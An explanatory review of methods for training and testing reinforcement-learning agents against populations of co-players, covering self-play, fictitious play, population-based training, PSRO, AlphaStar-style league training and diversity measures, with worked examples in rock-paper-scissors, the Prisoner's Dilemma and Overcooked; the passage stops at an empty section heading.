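# Training and testing AI agents against populations of co-players: methods from games of skill and their limits in mixed-motive games

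## Co-players, robustness and three kinds of game

Population play is a way of training and testing an AI agent with co-players sampled from a set of different agents, rather than with copies of itself. The agents in the set may be fixed or still learning. The technique belongs to multi-agent reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning in which several agents learn by trial and error from rewards that depend on what all of them do. Population play developed mostly in competitive games, where researchers use it to keep supplying a learning agent with good opponents. Interest has since spread to games in which the other agents are partners, or partners in some respects and rivals in others.

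An agent can do well with the agents it trained with and badly with others. *OvercookedV2* (Gessler, Ellis and colleagues, 2025) measured this problem in Overcooked, a simplified video game in which two cooks share a kitchen and both earn the same reward for each dish delivered. The researchers trained ten agents with one learning algorithm, changing only the random seed, which fixes the chance events of a training run. In the Counter Circuit kitchen, an agent scored 163 on average when paired with its own copy and 59 when paired with one of the other nine. In a simpler kitchen, Cramped Room, the averages were 259 and 257, so how robust a training method looks can depend on the kitchen.

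Much of the loss occurred because a stranger moves a little differently and the kitchen ends up in a state that the agent never saw in training, where it stops functioning. Gessler and colleagues therefore started training episodes from a wider range of states, while still letting each agent practise only with itself, and the score with strangers in Counter Circuit rose from 59 to 140. They then built a harder version of the game, in which cooks lack some of the information they need and have to infer it from each other's behaviour. The problem is harder to fix in this version, at least with ordinary reinforcement learning. *Coding Agents Are Zero-Shot Coordinators* (Chirra, Nakahashi and colleagues, 2026) reports that in one of its kitchens, agents trained that way scored 172 with themselves and 36 with one another, whereas policies that Claude Fable 5.1 wrote as computer code scored 200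 and 196. In another kitchen, however, policies written by Claude Opus 5 scored 209 with themselves but 120 with one another.

### Terms

A policy is a rule that maps what an agent has observed to what it does; game theorists use "strategy" in the same sense. A co-player is any other agent or person in the same game, whether rival, partner or both. *A review of cooperation in multi-agent learning* (Du, Leibo and colleagues, 2023) instead uses "co-player" only for games with some common interest, and "opponent" for the rest. The focal agent is the one being trained or tested.

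A best response is a policy that earns the most against a given co-player or mixture of co-players. A Nash equilibrium is a set of policies, one per player, in which each is a best response to the others, so no player gains by changing policy alone. Both depend on what the co-players do, which is why the choice of co-players matters so much in what follows.

Self-play means training an agent against copies of itself. Cross-play means pairing agents that trained separately, as in the Overcooked comparison above. These agents usually come from different runs of one algorithm, but *Theory of Mind Guided Strategy Adaptation for Zero-Shot Coordination* (2026) describes a stricter form that pairs agents from different algorithms. Success in the usual form is little evidence that an agent can work with people, though an agent that fails it is unlikely to. Coverage is how fully a set of co-players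 represents the kinds of behaviour that the focal agent may meet.

### Three payoff tables

Games fall into three classes according to how the players' rewards relate. In each table below, one player picks the row and the other simultaneously picks the column. Each cell lists the row player's reward first.

Rock-paper-scissors is a zero-sum game: one side's gain is the other's loss.

| | Rock | Paper | Scissors |
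|---|---|---|---|
| **Rock** | 0, 0 | −1, 1 | 1, −1 |
| **Paper** | 1, −1 | 0, 0 | −1, 1 |
| **Scissors** | −1, 1 | 1, −1 | 0, 0 |

Any predictable policy here has a best response that beats it. The only equilibrium is for both players to choose each option with probability one third, and a player who does so earns 0 on average no matter what the other does. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) points out that an equilibrium policy in any two-player zero-sum game similarly guarantees a certain payoff, even if the other player departs from equilibrium. A designer can therefore build a strong agent without knowing whom it will face. This is the theoretical backing for self-play, which reaches an equilibrium if it converges. Programs built this way have beaten the best human players at chess, Go and poker.

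The next game is a common-payoff game, in which all players receive the same reward. Two players each choose A or B and earn 1 if their choices match.

| | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| **A** | 1, 1 | 0, 0 |
| **B** | 0, 0 | 1, 1 |

"Both choose A" and "both choose B" are both equilibria. Each is a convention, meaning one of several equally workable ways to coordinate, which succeeds only if others follow it too. Self-play will settle on one of them by chance and then score a perfect 1. If two agents settle independently, and each convention is equally likely, they match half the time. With more options, they match less often. Hu, Lerer and colleagues (2020), in *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination*, used ten identical levers, for which the expected reward with a stranger is 0.1. Their self-play agents earned the full reward with themselves but failed to coordinate with agents from other runs.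 This failure can't be detected from the self-play score, which is 1 whichever lever a run settles on.

Conventions of this sort exist outside toy games. Hammond and colleagues fine-tuned two copies of GPT-3.5, already an old language model at the time, on different rules for making way for an emergency vehicle. One learned the American practice of pulling to the right and the other an Indian practice of pulling to the left. Either rule works if everyone follows it, but together the two models failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 simulated scenes, compared with 2 of 40 for models without the fine-tuning.

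The Prisoner's Dilemma is the standard example of a mixed-motive game, in which players' interests partly agree and partly conflict.

| | Cooperate | Defect |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **Defect** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

Defecting pays more whatever the other player does (5 rather than 3, or 1 rather than 0), so mutual defection is the only equilibrium of a single round. Both players then get 1, when they could have had 3 by cooperating. Not all mixed-motive games are this stark. Du and colleagues give the example of a football team whose players receive a bonus for each goal they score. Everyone still wants to win, but players can no longer count on a pass from a teammate who might prefer to shoot. The Cooperative AI Foundation says in its course unit *Mixed Motive Settings* that virtually all dealings between people are mixed-motive. Hammond and colleagues expect the same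 of dealings between AI agents that faithfully serve different users, because those users want partly different things.

When the Prisoner's Dilemma is repeated, a policy can react to earlier rounds. Tit-for-tat, for example, cooperates first and then copies the other player's last move. There is no longer one choice that is best against every co-player, so it matters greatly who the co-player is.

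### What a robustness test measures

A robustness test asks how well a focal agent does across co-players it did not choose. One common score is an average over a distribution of co-players:

average score = Σ (probability of meeting co-player *c*) × (score with *c*)

Another measure is the lowest score over a set of co-players. The average suits a designer who has some idea of how often each kind of co-player will turn up, while the minimum suits one who has to avoid the worst outcome above all else. *A Minimax Approach to Ad Hoc Teamwork* (Villin, Kleine Buening and Dimitrakakis, 2025) gives surgery as an example of the second case, and adds a score called worst-case regret. For each co-player, regret is the gap between the best score any policy could have achieved and the focal agent's score. Worst-case regret is the largest of these gaps. A single impossible co-player can make the plain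 minimum equally low for every agent, but it doesn't affect worst-case regret in this way, because regret is zero when no policy could have done better.

All of these scores depend on which co-players are in the set. To see how much, suppose we are choosing between two focal agents for a ten-round game of the Prisoner's Dilemma above, and there are three possible co-players.

| Focal agent | With tit-for-tat | With a constant defector | With a constant cooperator |
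|---|---|---|---|
| **Tit-for-tat** | 30 | 9 | 30 |
| **Constant defector** | 14 | 10 | 50 |

If the test contains tit-for-tat and a constant defector in equal numbers, the tit-for-tat agent has a higher average score than the defecting agent, 19.5 to 12. Adding a constant cooperator with equal weight reverses the order, to 23 for tit-for-tat and about 24.7 for the defecting agent, which leads because it exploits the cooperator. The ranking by minimum score also depends on which co-players are included. The defecting agent leads by 10 to 9 when the set includes a constant defector, but tit-for-tat leads by 30 to 14 when it doesn't. The ranking by worst-case regret changes too, because adding the constant cooperator raises tit-for-tat's worst regret from 2 to 20, above the defecting agent's 18.

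The two agents were the same in all of these comparisons. A claim that one agent is "more robust" than another is therefore incomplete without a list of the co-players and, for an average, their weights.

Villin and colleagues found such a reversal among trained agents. They used a three-round Prisoner's Dilemma with slightly different payoffs (4 each for mutual cooperation) and nine hand-written co-players, among them constant cooperation, constant defection and tit-for-tat. One agent learned a best response to an even mixture of training scenarios, while a second learned against whichever mixture was currently worst for it. The first agent averaged higher on the training set, 8.54 to 7.69. The second led by 8.34 to 8.07 on a test set of 512 randomised policies, each a fairly close variant of one of the original nine. Self-play did poorly throughout, averaging 7.25 on the training set, slightly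 below the 7.40 of an agent that acted at random.

The second agent did well on average, but the average doesn't show how poorly it did with cooperative co-players. Its worst score was 3.00 on both sets, the most any policy can get from three rounds against a constant defector. But its worst regret was 9.00, the highest in the comparison apart from self-play and a related method. Training against the worst mixture had kept it facing a constant defector, so it never learned how to respond to a co-player willing to cooperate. When two copies of a habitual defector meet, each scores 3 over three rounds instead of the 12 that cooperation would have given, a difference of 9.

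Villin and colleagues also prove that a worst-case guarantee can extend to unseen co-players. If every test co-player lies within a distance ε of some training co-player, the guaranteed minimum score drops by less than ε*T*²*r*/2, where *T* is the number of rounds and *r* is the largest reward in a round. The idea is sound and gives coverage a precise meaning, which is that every co-player the agent will meet must be close to one in the training set. But the bound is very loose. In their own experiment, ε was 0.5, *T* was 3 and *r* was 5, which allows a drop of up to 11.25 points from a minimum of 3, so the theorem added nothing to what the rules of the game already guaranteed. They also show that no comparable guarantee exists for the average score, because the test set might consist entirely of near-copies of the worst training co-player.

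### Choosing the co-players

An agent can get a good robustness score simply because it is tested with the same kinds of co-players it trained with. In *Evaluating the Robustness of Collaborative Agents* (2021), one training set mixed agents that imitate recorded human play with agents built from a hand-designed model of a partner's reasoning. Training on this mixture raised the average reward on a validation set considerably, most likely because the validation set mixed the same two kinds of agent. On separate tests of particular difficult situations, agents trained on the mixture did only about as well as agents trained with imitators alone.

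Testing an agent with many co-players does not help much if they all call for the same behaviour. *Minimum Coverage Sets for Training Robust Ad Hoc Teamwork Agents* (2023) offers a way to avoid this problem in common-payoff games. It defines a coverage set as a set of policies that contains at least one best response to every possible teammate. The set is minimal if removing any member would leave some teammate without a best response. In the matching game, {A, B} is a minimal coverage set because A or B is a best response however a partner mixes its choices. Testing with a thousand partners who all play A would still leave B untested. *ZSC-Eval* (2023), a toolkit for testing cooperative agents, applies a similar idea by picking evaluation partners whose best responses differ as much as possible.

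Chirra and colleagues are sceptical of taking this approach further, because co-players can be diverse and new to the agent without resembling anyone it will meet in use. In their own tests of this kind, they used only bots trained on records of human games and a bot that follows conventions used by human players. That is reasonable if the intended partners are people whose play is on record. It is less helpful for an agent that will meet other companies' AI systems, some of which do not exist yet. For such an agent, there seems to be little alternative to generating the co-players.

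Hammond and colleagues argue in a February 2025 report from the Cooperative AI Foundation that to understand the risks that training among other agents can create, researchers must be able to "accurately and efficiently generate diverse populations of co-players". An agent that does well among others with similar objectives may fail when one co-player is adversarial or malicious. Developers often test whether an agent copes with new environments, and by this argument they should also test it with new co-players. *Evaluating Generalization Capabilities of LLM-Based Agents in Mixed-Motive Scenarios Using Concordia* (2025) likewise treats environments and co-players as separate axes of generalisation.

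Their second reason is theoretical. Proofs that a multi-agent learning algorithm converges (the agents' policies eventually settle down) or that its outcome is stable often assume that the other agents learn in the same or nearly the same way. In practice, one company's agent may face another company's agent that learns by a different rule, a fixed program that does not learn, and a person. A convergence proof that assumes identical learners does not cover that group, so testing is needed to find out how the agent behaves in it.

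The accuracy and efficiency they ask for are in tension. Accuracy requires co-players that resemble those the agent will meet, while efficiency limits how many a developer can train. In November 2026 Chirra and colleagues still described population training as costly, and thought it unclear how to build a population that covers the full range of likely partners.

Researchers have worked on this longest in competitive games. *Social diversity and social preferences in mixed-motive reinforcement learning* (2020) observed that population methods had gradually displaced self-play in games of pure conflict, while the effects of varied co-players in mixed-motive games had received little attention. An opponent in rock-paper-scissors is useful if it exposes a weakness. It is less obvious what makes a useful partner in the matching game, or a useful co-player in the Prisoner's Dilemma, where the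 co-player might cooperate, retaliate or exploit. It is an open question whether methods that supply good opponents in competitive games also supply the right co-players in the other two kinds of game.

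## How populations of co-players are trained

Methods for training agents among other agents repeatedly choose co-players for a learning agent, then improve the agent by reinforcement learning in games with them. The methods differ mainly in how they choose co-players. The simplest uses the agent's own latest copy, while the most elaborate runs a league in which some agents are trained only to find weaknesses in others.

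### Self-play and fictitious play

Self-play starts from one policy, which may act at random or imitate people. The agent plays against a copy of itself, and the learning algorithm shifts the policy towards actions that earned more reward. The copy receives the same update and play resumes. Because the co-player is always a copy of the current agent, the agent practises against only one way of playing at a time. When training ends, the designer keeps the latest version.

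This can go wrong in rock-paper-scissors. Suppose the first policy always plays Rock, and each round of training finds a full best response to the latest version. The agent switches to Paper, then Scissors, then back to Rock, and the cycle repeats. Every version beats the one before it, so training appears to succeed at each step.

Fictitious play, a procedure from 1951, keeps the old versions of the agent. At each step the agent learns a best response to an equal mixture of all the policies so far, and that response is added to the mixture. Starting from Rock, the agent adds Paper, and then Paper again, because Paper is still the best reply to half Rock and half Paper. If it breaks ties in favour of a change, it next adds Scissors three times and then returns to Rock. The agent cycles through Rock, Paper and Scissors in the same order as in self-play, but the output is the whole mixture.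 After six policies the mixture is one sixth Rock, one third Paper and one half Scissors. As more policies are added, the proportions keep swinging around one third each, but the swings shrink.

In any two-player zero-sum game, this mixture converges to a Nash equilibrium. Lanctot, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017) note in *A Unified Game-Theoretic Approach to Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* that fictitious play also converges in common-payoff games, although in the matching game it could converge to either convention.

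With neural networks, the usual version of fictitious play saves snapshots of the agent during training and draws opponents from them at random. In *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning*, Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues compared this method with self-play in a cut-down experiment on StarCraft II, a video game in which players build up an economy and an army. Self-play produced the stronger agent, with an Elo rating (a measure of strength based on game results) of 1,519, compared with 1,143 for fictitious play. But the self-play agent was more forgetful, and its lowest win rate against its own past versions averaged 46%, compared with 69% for fictitious play. Fictitious play is slow partly because the agent spends many games on old opponents it already beats almost every time.

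### Population play and population-based training

Population play trains several policies at once. For each game, a matchmaking rule draws players from the population, and each learner updates its policy from its own experience. The designer can then deploy the strongest policy or keep the whole set as co-players for another agent.

In the basic procedure, the agents in a population differ only because they start with different random weights and often have different hyperparameters, which are settings such as the size of each learning update. Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Diverse Risk Preferences in Population-based Self-play*, judge that the variety this produces "falls short", and propose giving the agents different attitudes to risk. Their algorithm weights the difference between a move's outcome and the agent's expectation by τ, a number between 0 and 1, if the outcome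 is better than expected, and by 1 − τ if it is worse. An agent with τ near 0 prepares for the worst case and one with τ near 1 plays for the best case, while τ = ½ gives ordinary reinforcement learning. In competitive games, the resulting populations played as well as or better than those from existing methods, and developed visibly different styles.

Population-based training (PBT) in the strict sense is a method for tuning hyperparameters. Jaderberg, Dalibard and colleagues (2017), in *Population Based Training of Neural Networks*, introduced it for neural networks in general. It begins with a set of networks that have different weights and hyperparameters and train in parallel. Each network repeats the following cycle:

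1. Train for a while with the current hyperparameters.
2. Measure performance on the score that the designer cares about.
3. If other networks are doing better, copy the weights and hyperparameters of one of them. This is the "exploit" step.
4. Change the copied hyperparameters at random and continue training. This is the "explore" step.

PBT outputs the best network at the end of training. That network's hyperparameters will usually have changed along the way, which helps when different stages need different settings. The networks don't have to interact. Jaderberg, Dalibard and colleagues also used PBT for machine translation and image generation, where there are no co-players in the relevant sense.

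When the networks do play one another, PBT can reduce the variety of co-players as well as add to it. The explore step creates new settings, but the exploit step replaces one policy with a copy of another. PBT is also greedy, meaning that it favours whatever performs best now. *Faster Improvement Rate Population Based Training* (2021) gives the example of learning rates. People who tune by hand often keep the rate high for much of training because this improves performance later, and PBT can do worse by lowering it too soon. For the same reason, PBT could presumably replace an unusual player that loses now but would later become a useful opponent.

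Many researchers nevertheless use the name "population-based training" for any training in which members of a population play one another, so readers may need to check whether a paper means the copying and tuning, the playing together, or both.

### Capture the Flag

*Human-level performance in first-person multiplayer games with population-based deep reinforcement learning* (Jaderberg, Czarnecki and colleagues, 2018) describes the best-known system to use both. Jaderberg and colleagues trained 30 agents to play Capture the Flag in a modified version of the video game Quake III Arena. In each game, two teams of two try to carry each other's flag back to their own base on a newly generated map. The agents saw only the screen image and the points the game awarded. An agent rewarded only for winning learned nothing, because one result at the end of a five-minute game gives little information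 about which of 4,500 actions helped. Each agent therefore had its own rewards for 13 kinds of event, such as picking up a flag.

In each training game, an agent played with teammates and opponents from the population, with a bias towards players of similar skill so that the result would be uncertain enough to learn from. During training, PBT periodically took two agents and estimated from past results how often a team of one would beat a team of the other. If the estimate passed 70%, the weaker agent copied the stronger one's policy, rewards and hyperparameters. Each copied reward value and hyperparameter then had a 5% chance of being raised or lowered by 20%.

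The researchers held a tournament with 40 people experienced in such games, on maps that neither the agents nor the people had seen. A pair of agents captured on average 16 more flags per game than a pair of people. People beat a pair of agents only when they had an agent as a teammate, and then with a probability of 5%. The agents hit with 80% of their shots, compared with 48% for people, and reacted to a new opponent in about half the time. But they still won more often than people when the researchers lowered the agents' accuracy to the human level.

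Two professional games testers then found a weakness that population training had left in the agents. On a single fixed map, after six hours of practice, they could win consistently by charting the agents' usual routes and coordinating to avoid them. When the map changed every game, they found no such strategy and won only 25% of the time.

Jaderberg, Czarnecki and colleagues list the difficulty of keeping a population diverse as one limit of their method. They compared self-play with training in a population, but the population version also used PBT's tuning, so the comparison doesn't isolate the benefit of varied co-players.

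### Policy-space response oracles

Lanctot and colleagues take a more deliberate approach to choosing co-players, which they call policy-space response oracles (PSRO). An "oracle" here is any procedure that returns a best response, and in practice it is a run of reinforcement learning. PSRO needs a game, at least one starting policy for each player, and a rule for turning a table of results into a mixture of policies. It then repeats four steps:

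1. Play the policies found so far against one another and record the average rewards in a table.
2. Treat this table as a small game, in which each player chooses a whole policy instead of a single move, and compute a mixture for each player. A common choice is a Nash equilibrium of the small game.
3. For each player, train a new policy as an approximate best response to the other players' mixtures, holding those mixtures fixed.
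4. Add the new policies to the table.

The process stops when no new policy does better than the current mixture, or when the computing budget runs out. It produces a set of policies and a mixture over them. The policies differ because each new one has to beat a mixture of the earlier ones, which usually requires doing something different.

Starting with Rock alone, PSRO with equilibrium mixtures solves rock-paper-scissors as follows:

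| Policies in the table | Equilibrium of the table | Best response |
|---|---|---|
| Rock | Always Rock | Paper |
| Rock, Paper | Always Paper | Scissors |
| Rock, Paper, Scissors | One third each | Nothing earns more than 0, so stop |

PSRO reaches the exact equilibrium after adding two policies because it recalculates the weights, while fictitious play only approaches the equilibrium as repeated responses shift an average. The designer has to deploy the mixture because the newest policy alone is Scissors, which always loses to Rock.

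Rock-paper-scissors is also a worst case for PSRO, which had to find every strategy in the game before it could stop. That would be infeasible in poker or StarCraft, but Lanctot and colleagues point to evidence that equilibria in many larger games need only a small share of the possible strategies.

Several older methods are special cases of PSRO that differ in how they weight the opponent's policies in step 2. Putting all the weight on the opponent's latest finished policy gives the endless cycle from Rock to Paper to Scissors. Independent reinforcement learning, in which each agent treats the others as part of its environment, puts all the weight on the policy the opponent is still learning. Fictitious play weights all past policies equally. The double oracle algorithm, which PSRO extends from individual moves to whole policies, uses equilibrium weights.

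An equilibrium is not always the best mixture to train against. In the second row of the table above, Rock has zero weight, so the next policy gets no practice against it. Lanctot and colleagues therefore guaranteed every policy some minimum probability. Spreading 40% of the probability across all policies gave the least exploitable results in Leduc poker, a small game with six cards. A neural-network version of fictitious play eventually became even less exploitable, but PSRO won more from fixed, weaker opponents.

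The algorithm doesn't require a zero-sum game, and *Multi-Agent Training beyond Zero-Sum with Correlated Equilibrium Meta-Solvers* (2021) adapts it to other games by drawing the players' policies jointly rather than separately.

### Measuring dependence on a training partner

Lanctot and colleagues developed PSRO partly in response to a problem they had measured in independent reinforcement learning. They trained several pairs of agents in the same way, changing only the random seed. They then let the first player from each run play with the second player from every run, and averaged the two players' combined reward over 100 episodes. If *D* is the average for agents that trained together and *O* is the average for agents from different runs, then:

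average proportional loss = (*D* − *O*) / *D*

This effect is called joint policy correlation. It is measured as the proportion of their score that agents lose in cross-play, when they are paired with partners they did not train with. A large loss means that the policies depend on habits their training partners happened to develop. The Overcooked agents, for example, lose 64% in the Counter Circuit kitchen.

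The main experiment used Laser Tag, a grid-world game in which a player sees only part of the map and earns a point for hitting the other player twice with a beam. The other player then returns to a starting point but loses no points, so the game isn't zero-sum. The measure would be useless in a zero-sum game because the combined reward would always be 0. The comparison method was a parallel version of PSRO, which trains ten levels of policies at the same time, each against a mixture of policies from its own level and those below.

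| Map | Independent learning: same run | Different runs | Loss | Parallel PSRO: same run | Different runs | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| small2 | 30.44 | 20.03 | 34.2% | 28.20 | 26.63 | 5.5% |
| small3 | 23.06 | 9.06 | 62.5% | 27.00 | 23.45 | 8.2% |
| small4 | 20.15 | 5.71 | 71.7% | 18.72 | 15.90 | 15.0% |

The losses for small3 are as Lanctot and colleagues report them, but their averages imply losses of about 61% and 13%. Either way, PSRO removed most of the loss on all three maps. The problem was worse on the larger maps, where agents could see a smaller part of what was going on. It hardly arose in two other games, one about collecting apples and one about reaching a destination, probably because neither required agents to adapt to each other.

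PSRO's agents were more robust, but with their own partners they scored slightly less than independent learners did on two of the three maps, and in the destination game they scored 90 compared with the independent learners' 109. Some of the robustness came from deploying a mixture of policies. When the researchers used only the top-level policy on small2, the loss rose from 5.5% to 14.7%. As is usual in cross-play, all the strangers in these tests were trained by the same method as the agents they played with.

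### League training

League training gives agents different roles. Vinyals and colleagues devised it for AlphaStar, the StarCraft II system that DeepMind presented in 2019. All its agents first imitated recorded human games and then improved by reinforcement learning. At intervals, the system froze a copy of an agent and added it to the league as a permanent opponent.

The main agents are the ones the designer wants to use. They played 35% of their games against current main agents, as in self-play, and 50% against past members of the league. The remaining 15% were against old main agents they could no longer beat and past exploiters that had once beaten them.

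Main exploiters trained only against the main agents, to find their weaknesses. Once an exploiter beat all three main agents in more than 70% of games, or ran out of time, a frozen copy of it joined the league and the exploiter was reset to its starting version, which had learned to imitate human play. A main exploiter needs only one trick that works against the main agents, even if it isn't good in general. Because the copy stays in the league, the main agents have to learn to counter that trick.

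League exploiters looked for strategies that no member of the league could beat. They trained against all past members. Each time a copy of an exploiter joined the league, that exploiter had a 25% chance of restarting its training.

To avoid wasting games on easy opponents, AlphaStar used prioritised sampling. Agent *A* met past player *B* with probability

*f*(*A*'s win rate against *B*) / Σ *f*(*A*'s win rate against *C*)

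where the sum runs over all candidates *C*. The usual choice was *f*(*x*) = (1 − *x*)^*p*, with a larger *p* concentrating more of the games on the hardest opponents. Suppose that an agent beats three past players in 90%, 50% and 20% of games, and that *p* is 2. It will then play about 1% of its games against the easiest player, 28% against the middle one and 71% against the hardest. When the hardest opponents were too strong to learn from, AlphaStar could use *f*(*x*) = *x*(1 − *x*) instead, which favours even matches. In this example, the middle player would get half the games.

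The full league had 12 learning agents: one main agent, one main exploiter and two league exploiters for each of StarCraft's three races. It created almost 900 players in 44 days. DeepMind then entered the main agents anonymously in the game's official online matches. They reached Grandmaster level with all three races and ranked above 99.8% of rated human players. Vinyals and colleagues caution that these matches do not directly measure whether someone could learn to exploit AlphaStar by playing it repeatedly.

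Training with exploiters made the main agents stronger. In scaled-down experiments, main agents reached an Elo rating of 1,540 without exploiters, 1,693 with main exploiters, and 1,824 with both kinds of exploiter. Exploiters also accounted for much of the league's variety. Among the players of one race, about 3 million rock-paper-scissors cycles included at least one exploiter, but only about 200 consisted entirely of main agents. *A Robust and Opponent-Aware League Training Method for StarCraft II* later gave exploiters specific goals, which made them considerably better at finding weaknesses.

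Human records mattered at least as much. AlphaStar learned from 971,000 recorded games, and its agents were penalized throughout training for straying far from human play. Some were also rewarded for following a strategy taken from a human game. In another cut-down experiment, an agent that learned without any human data rated only 149, below the 418 of the game's "very easy" built-in opponent. People had largely supplied the variety of strategies that the league refined and tested, so its success does not show that a population can generate such variety without human data.

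### Rewarding diversity directly

Instead of hoping that variety will emerge, a designer can pay for it with a diversity bonus. The new policy is then the one that maximises

reward against the current mixture + λ × diversity of the new policy

where λ sets how much reward the designer will give up for variety. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Simulation-Free PSRO*, distinguish two ways of measuring diversity. Behavioural diversity compares what policies do, such as which actions they take in the same situation. Response diversity compares how they fare against a set of opponents, using the table of who beats whom.

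*Open-ended Learning in Symmetric Zero-sum Games* (2019) offers a measure based on such a table, called effective diversity. Let *pᵢ* be the weight of policy *i* in the table's equilibrium, and let *φ*(*i*, *j*) be the amount by which *i* beats *j*, which is negative if *i* loses. Then:

effective diversity = Σ *pᵢ* *pⱼ* max(*φ*(*i*, *j*), 0)

where the sum covers all pairs. With Rock, Paper and Scissors at one third each, there are three winning pairs with a weight of one ninth each, so effective diversity is ⅓. With only Rock and Paper, the equilibrium puts all its weight on Paper and the measure is 0. It stays at 0 if we add a thousand copies of Paper. Size therefore counts for nothing by itself, and weak policies don't count either, however unusual they are.

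The same paper raises effective diversity by training each policy in the equilibrium to win by more against the opponents it can beat, while counting its losses as zero. The aim is a robust set of specialists that make up for one another's weaknesses.

It also proves that adding a policy that beats the equilibrium mixture always enlarges the population's "gamescape", roughly the range of results that the population can achieve by mixing its members. A policy that beats the equilibrium mixture can't be equivalent to any mixture of existing members, because those can at best tie with the equilibrium. *Modelling Behavioural Diversity for Learning in Open-Ended Games* (2021) proves a similar result for best responses trained with its own diversity bonus.

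The value of a larger gamescape is less clear. Liu and colleagues argue that enlarging it does not necessarily bring the population closer to an equilibrium of the full game. They favour behavioural measures, which also work without a payoff table, but behaviour can differ in ways that never affect a result. *Unifying Behavioral and Response Diversity for Open-ended Learning in Zero-sum Games* (2021) combines both kinds of measure and notes that researchers have no consistent definition of diversity. Jiang and colleagues add that most work with table-based bonuses has used small matrix games or ready-made tables, because filling in a table for a large game takes a lot of computation. These bonuses don't work in common-payoff games, since neither player beats the other.

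### What the methods cost

Self-play and fictitious play train one policy at a time, although fictitious play also has to store old policies. Population play and PBT multiply the computation by the number of agents, but the agents can train in parallel, so with enough machines PBT takes no longer than a single run.

League training has used the most computation. AlphaStar used 32 of Google's specialised chips for each of its 12 agents for 44 days, or about 17,000 chip-days, plus ordinary processors to run 16,000 simultaneous matches per agent. *TStarBot-X* (2020) describes an attempt to use the same method with far less computation. Its system had five learning agents in its league, generated game experience at 1/73 of AlphaStar's speed, and learned from it at 1/30 of AlphaStar's speed.

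In PSRO, the table can cost more than the training. Suppose that there are *N* players with *M* policies each, and that each combination needs *K* games for a reliable average. After each player has added its latest policy, the number of new games to play is:

(*M*^*N* − (*M* − 1)^*N*) × *K*

Liu and colleagues give the example of four players with ten policies each. With 1,000 games per combination, the formula gives about 3.4 million games, while training one best response usually takes about 10,000. The difference comes mostly from the number of players, since the formula gives only 19,000 games for two players.

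The system avoids these extra games by filling in a rough table with the results of a new policy's training games against existing policies. These results are somewhat out of date, because the policy keeps improving while it plays, but they are good enough to identify weak policies. The system keeps only a limited number of policies (30 worked well in tests) and drops one whenever a new one arrives.

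To choose which policy to discard, the system finds the equilibrium of the table, sets aside the policies in it, and repeats this with the rest until none are left. It then discards the policy with the least weight in the last group. Dropping the policy with the lowest average would be risky, because it might be the only one that beats the strongest player. Ordinary PSRO took 1.8 times as long as the new method in two-player Goofspiel, a bidding card game, 2.6 times as long in Leduc poker and 6.2 times as long in three-player Goofspiel. The new method also produced better play in all three. Its main drawback is that a rough table makes it harder to work out the final mixture to deploy.

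PSRO also needs a lot of training because it trains a separate best response for every player. *Sample-Efficient Policy Space Response Oracles with Joint Experience Best Response* (Bighashdel, Simão and Oliehoek, 2026) instead trains all the players' responses on one shared set of games. The simplest version failed in Leduc poker because the recorded games contained too few of the moves that a better policy would make. Mixing the responses being trained into the play that generates the data fixed this. With an equal mix of old and new policies, the method came close to PSRO's accuracy with half as many training games.

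They also prove that, if each response is within ε of the best possible, the outcome is within ε + 2*R*δ of an equilibrium, where *R* is the range of possible payoffs and δ is the share of play that comes from the new responses. But δ was 0.5 at the setting that worked best, so the bound allows an error as large as the entire payoff range. The evidence for the method is therefore experimental, and includes results from poker and three simulated movement games. A more radical way to reduce training is to have a language model write the policies as code, as Chirra and colleagues did in Overcooked.

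## Games of skill and why populations work in them

The Capture the Flag population had 30 agents, and the AlphaStar league had almost 900. Both are tiny compared with the number of policies possible in such games. Even tic-tac-toe has about 10^567 policies that behave differently in at least one situation. The success of such small populations therefore needs an explanation.

*Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops* (Czarnecki, Gidel et al., 2020) examines the structure of the games people choose to play to explain why training against populations works in them. In these games, players who improve with practice start to beat less experienced players. This means the games have a strong transitive part, where "transitive" means that if one policy beats a second and the second beats a third, the first also beats the third. The games also allow several styles of play at about the same level,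 and these styles can beat one another in cycles. A chess opening, for example, may work well against some openings but not against all of them.

Czarnecki and colleagues hypothesize that most cycles occur among policies of middling strength. They expect few cycles among the strongest policies, because results at that level depend mostly on skill, and few among the very weakest, because not many policies lose to everything. If height stands for strength and width for the number of policies in cycles, the game looks like a spinning top. They call a game with this shape a Game of Skill.

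### A game with five policies

The theory covers two-player zero-sum games in which both players have the same options. If one player moves first, they play twice, swapping roles. The payoff of policy *x* against policy *y* is *f*(*x*, *y*), so *f*(*y*, *x*) = −*f*(*x*, *y*), and *x* beats *y* if *f*(*x*, *y*) is positive.

A small game of skill has five policies. Policy A beats the other four, Z loses to the other four, and R, P and S form a rock-paper-scissors cycle. Each cell gives the payoff to the row policy.

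| | A | R | P | S | Z |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **A** | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| **R** | −1 | 0 | −1 | 1 | 1 |
| **P** | −1 | 1 | 0 | −1 | 1 |
| **S** | −1 | −1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| **Z** | −1 | −1 | −1 | −1 | 0 |

Suppose that we train a population of fixed size. At each step, a newcomer that beats the population on average replaces the oldest member. Suppose also that we are unlucky, and training always finds the weakest policy that qualifies. A population of two can then go round for ever:

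| Population, oldest first | Weakest qualifying newcomer | Its total payoff |
|---|---|---|
| R, P | P | 1 |
| P, P | S | 2 |
| P, S | S | 1 |
| S, S | R | 2 |
| S, R | R | 1 |
| R, R | P | 2 |

The next population is R and P again. A would have qualified at every step, but nothing forced training to find it.

Half of these newcomers are copies of a policy already in the population. If we ruled out copies, only A could join R and P, because S beats P but loses to R and so totals 0. Allowing copies is more realistic, though, because training can easily produce a near-copy of an existing agent.

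In a population that holds R, P and S, another R would tie with R, lose to P and beat S, for a total of 0. Another P or S would also total 0, and Z would total −3. Only A can join, and after that only more copies of A can join, until the population consists entirely of A.

This result depends on the population covering the different styles of play at its skill level, and having three members does not guarantee that. In rock-paper-scissors, a population of two rocks and one paper can fill up with copies of paper, then scissors, then rock, without ever holding all three at once.

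### Layers and clusters

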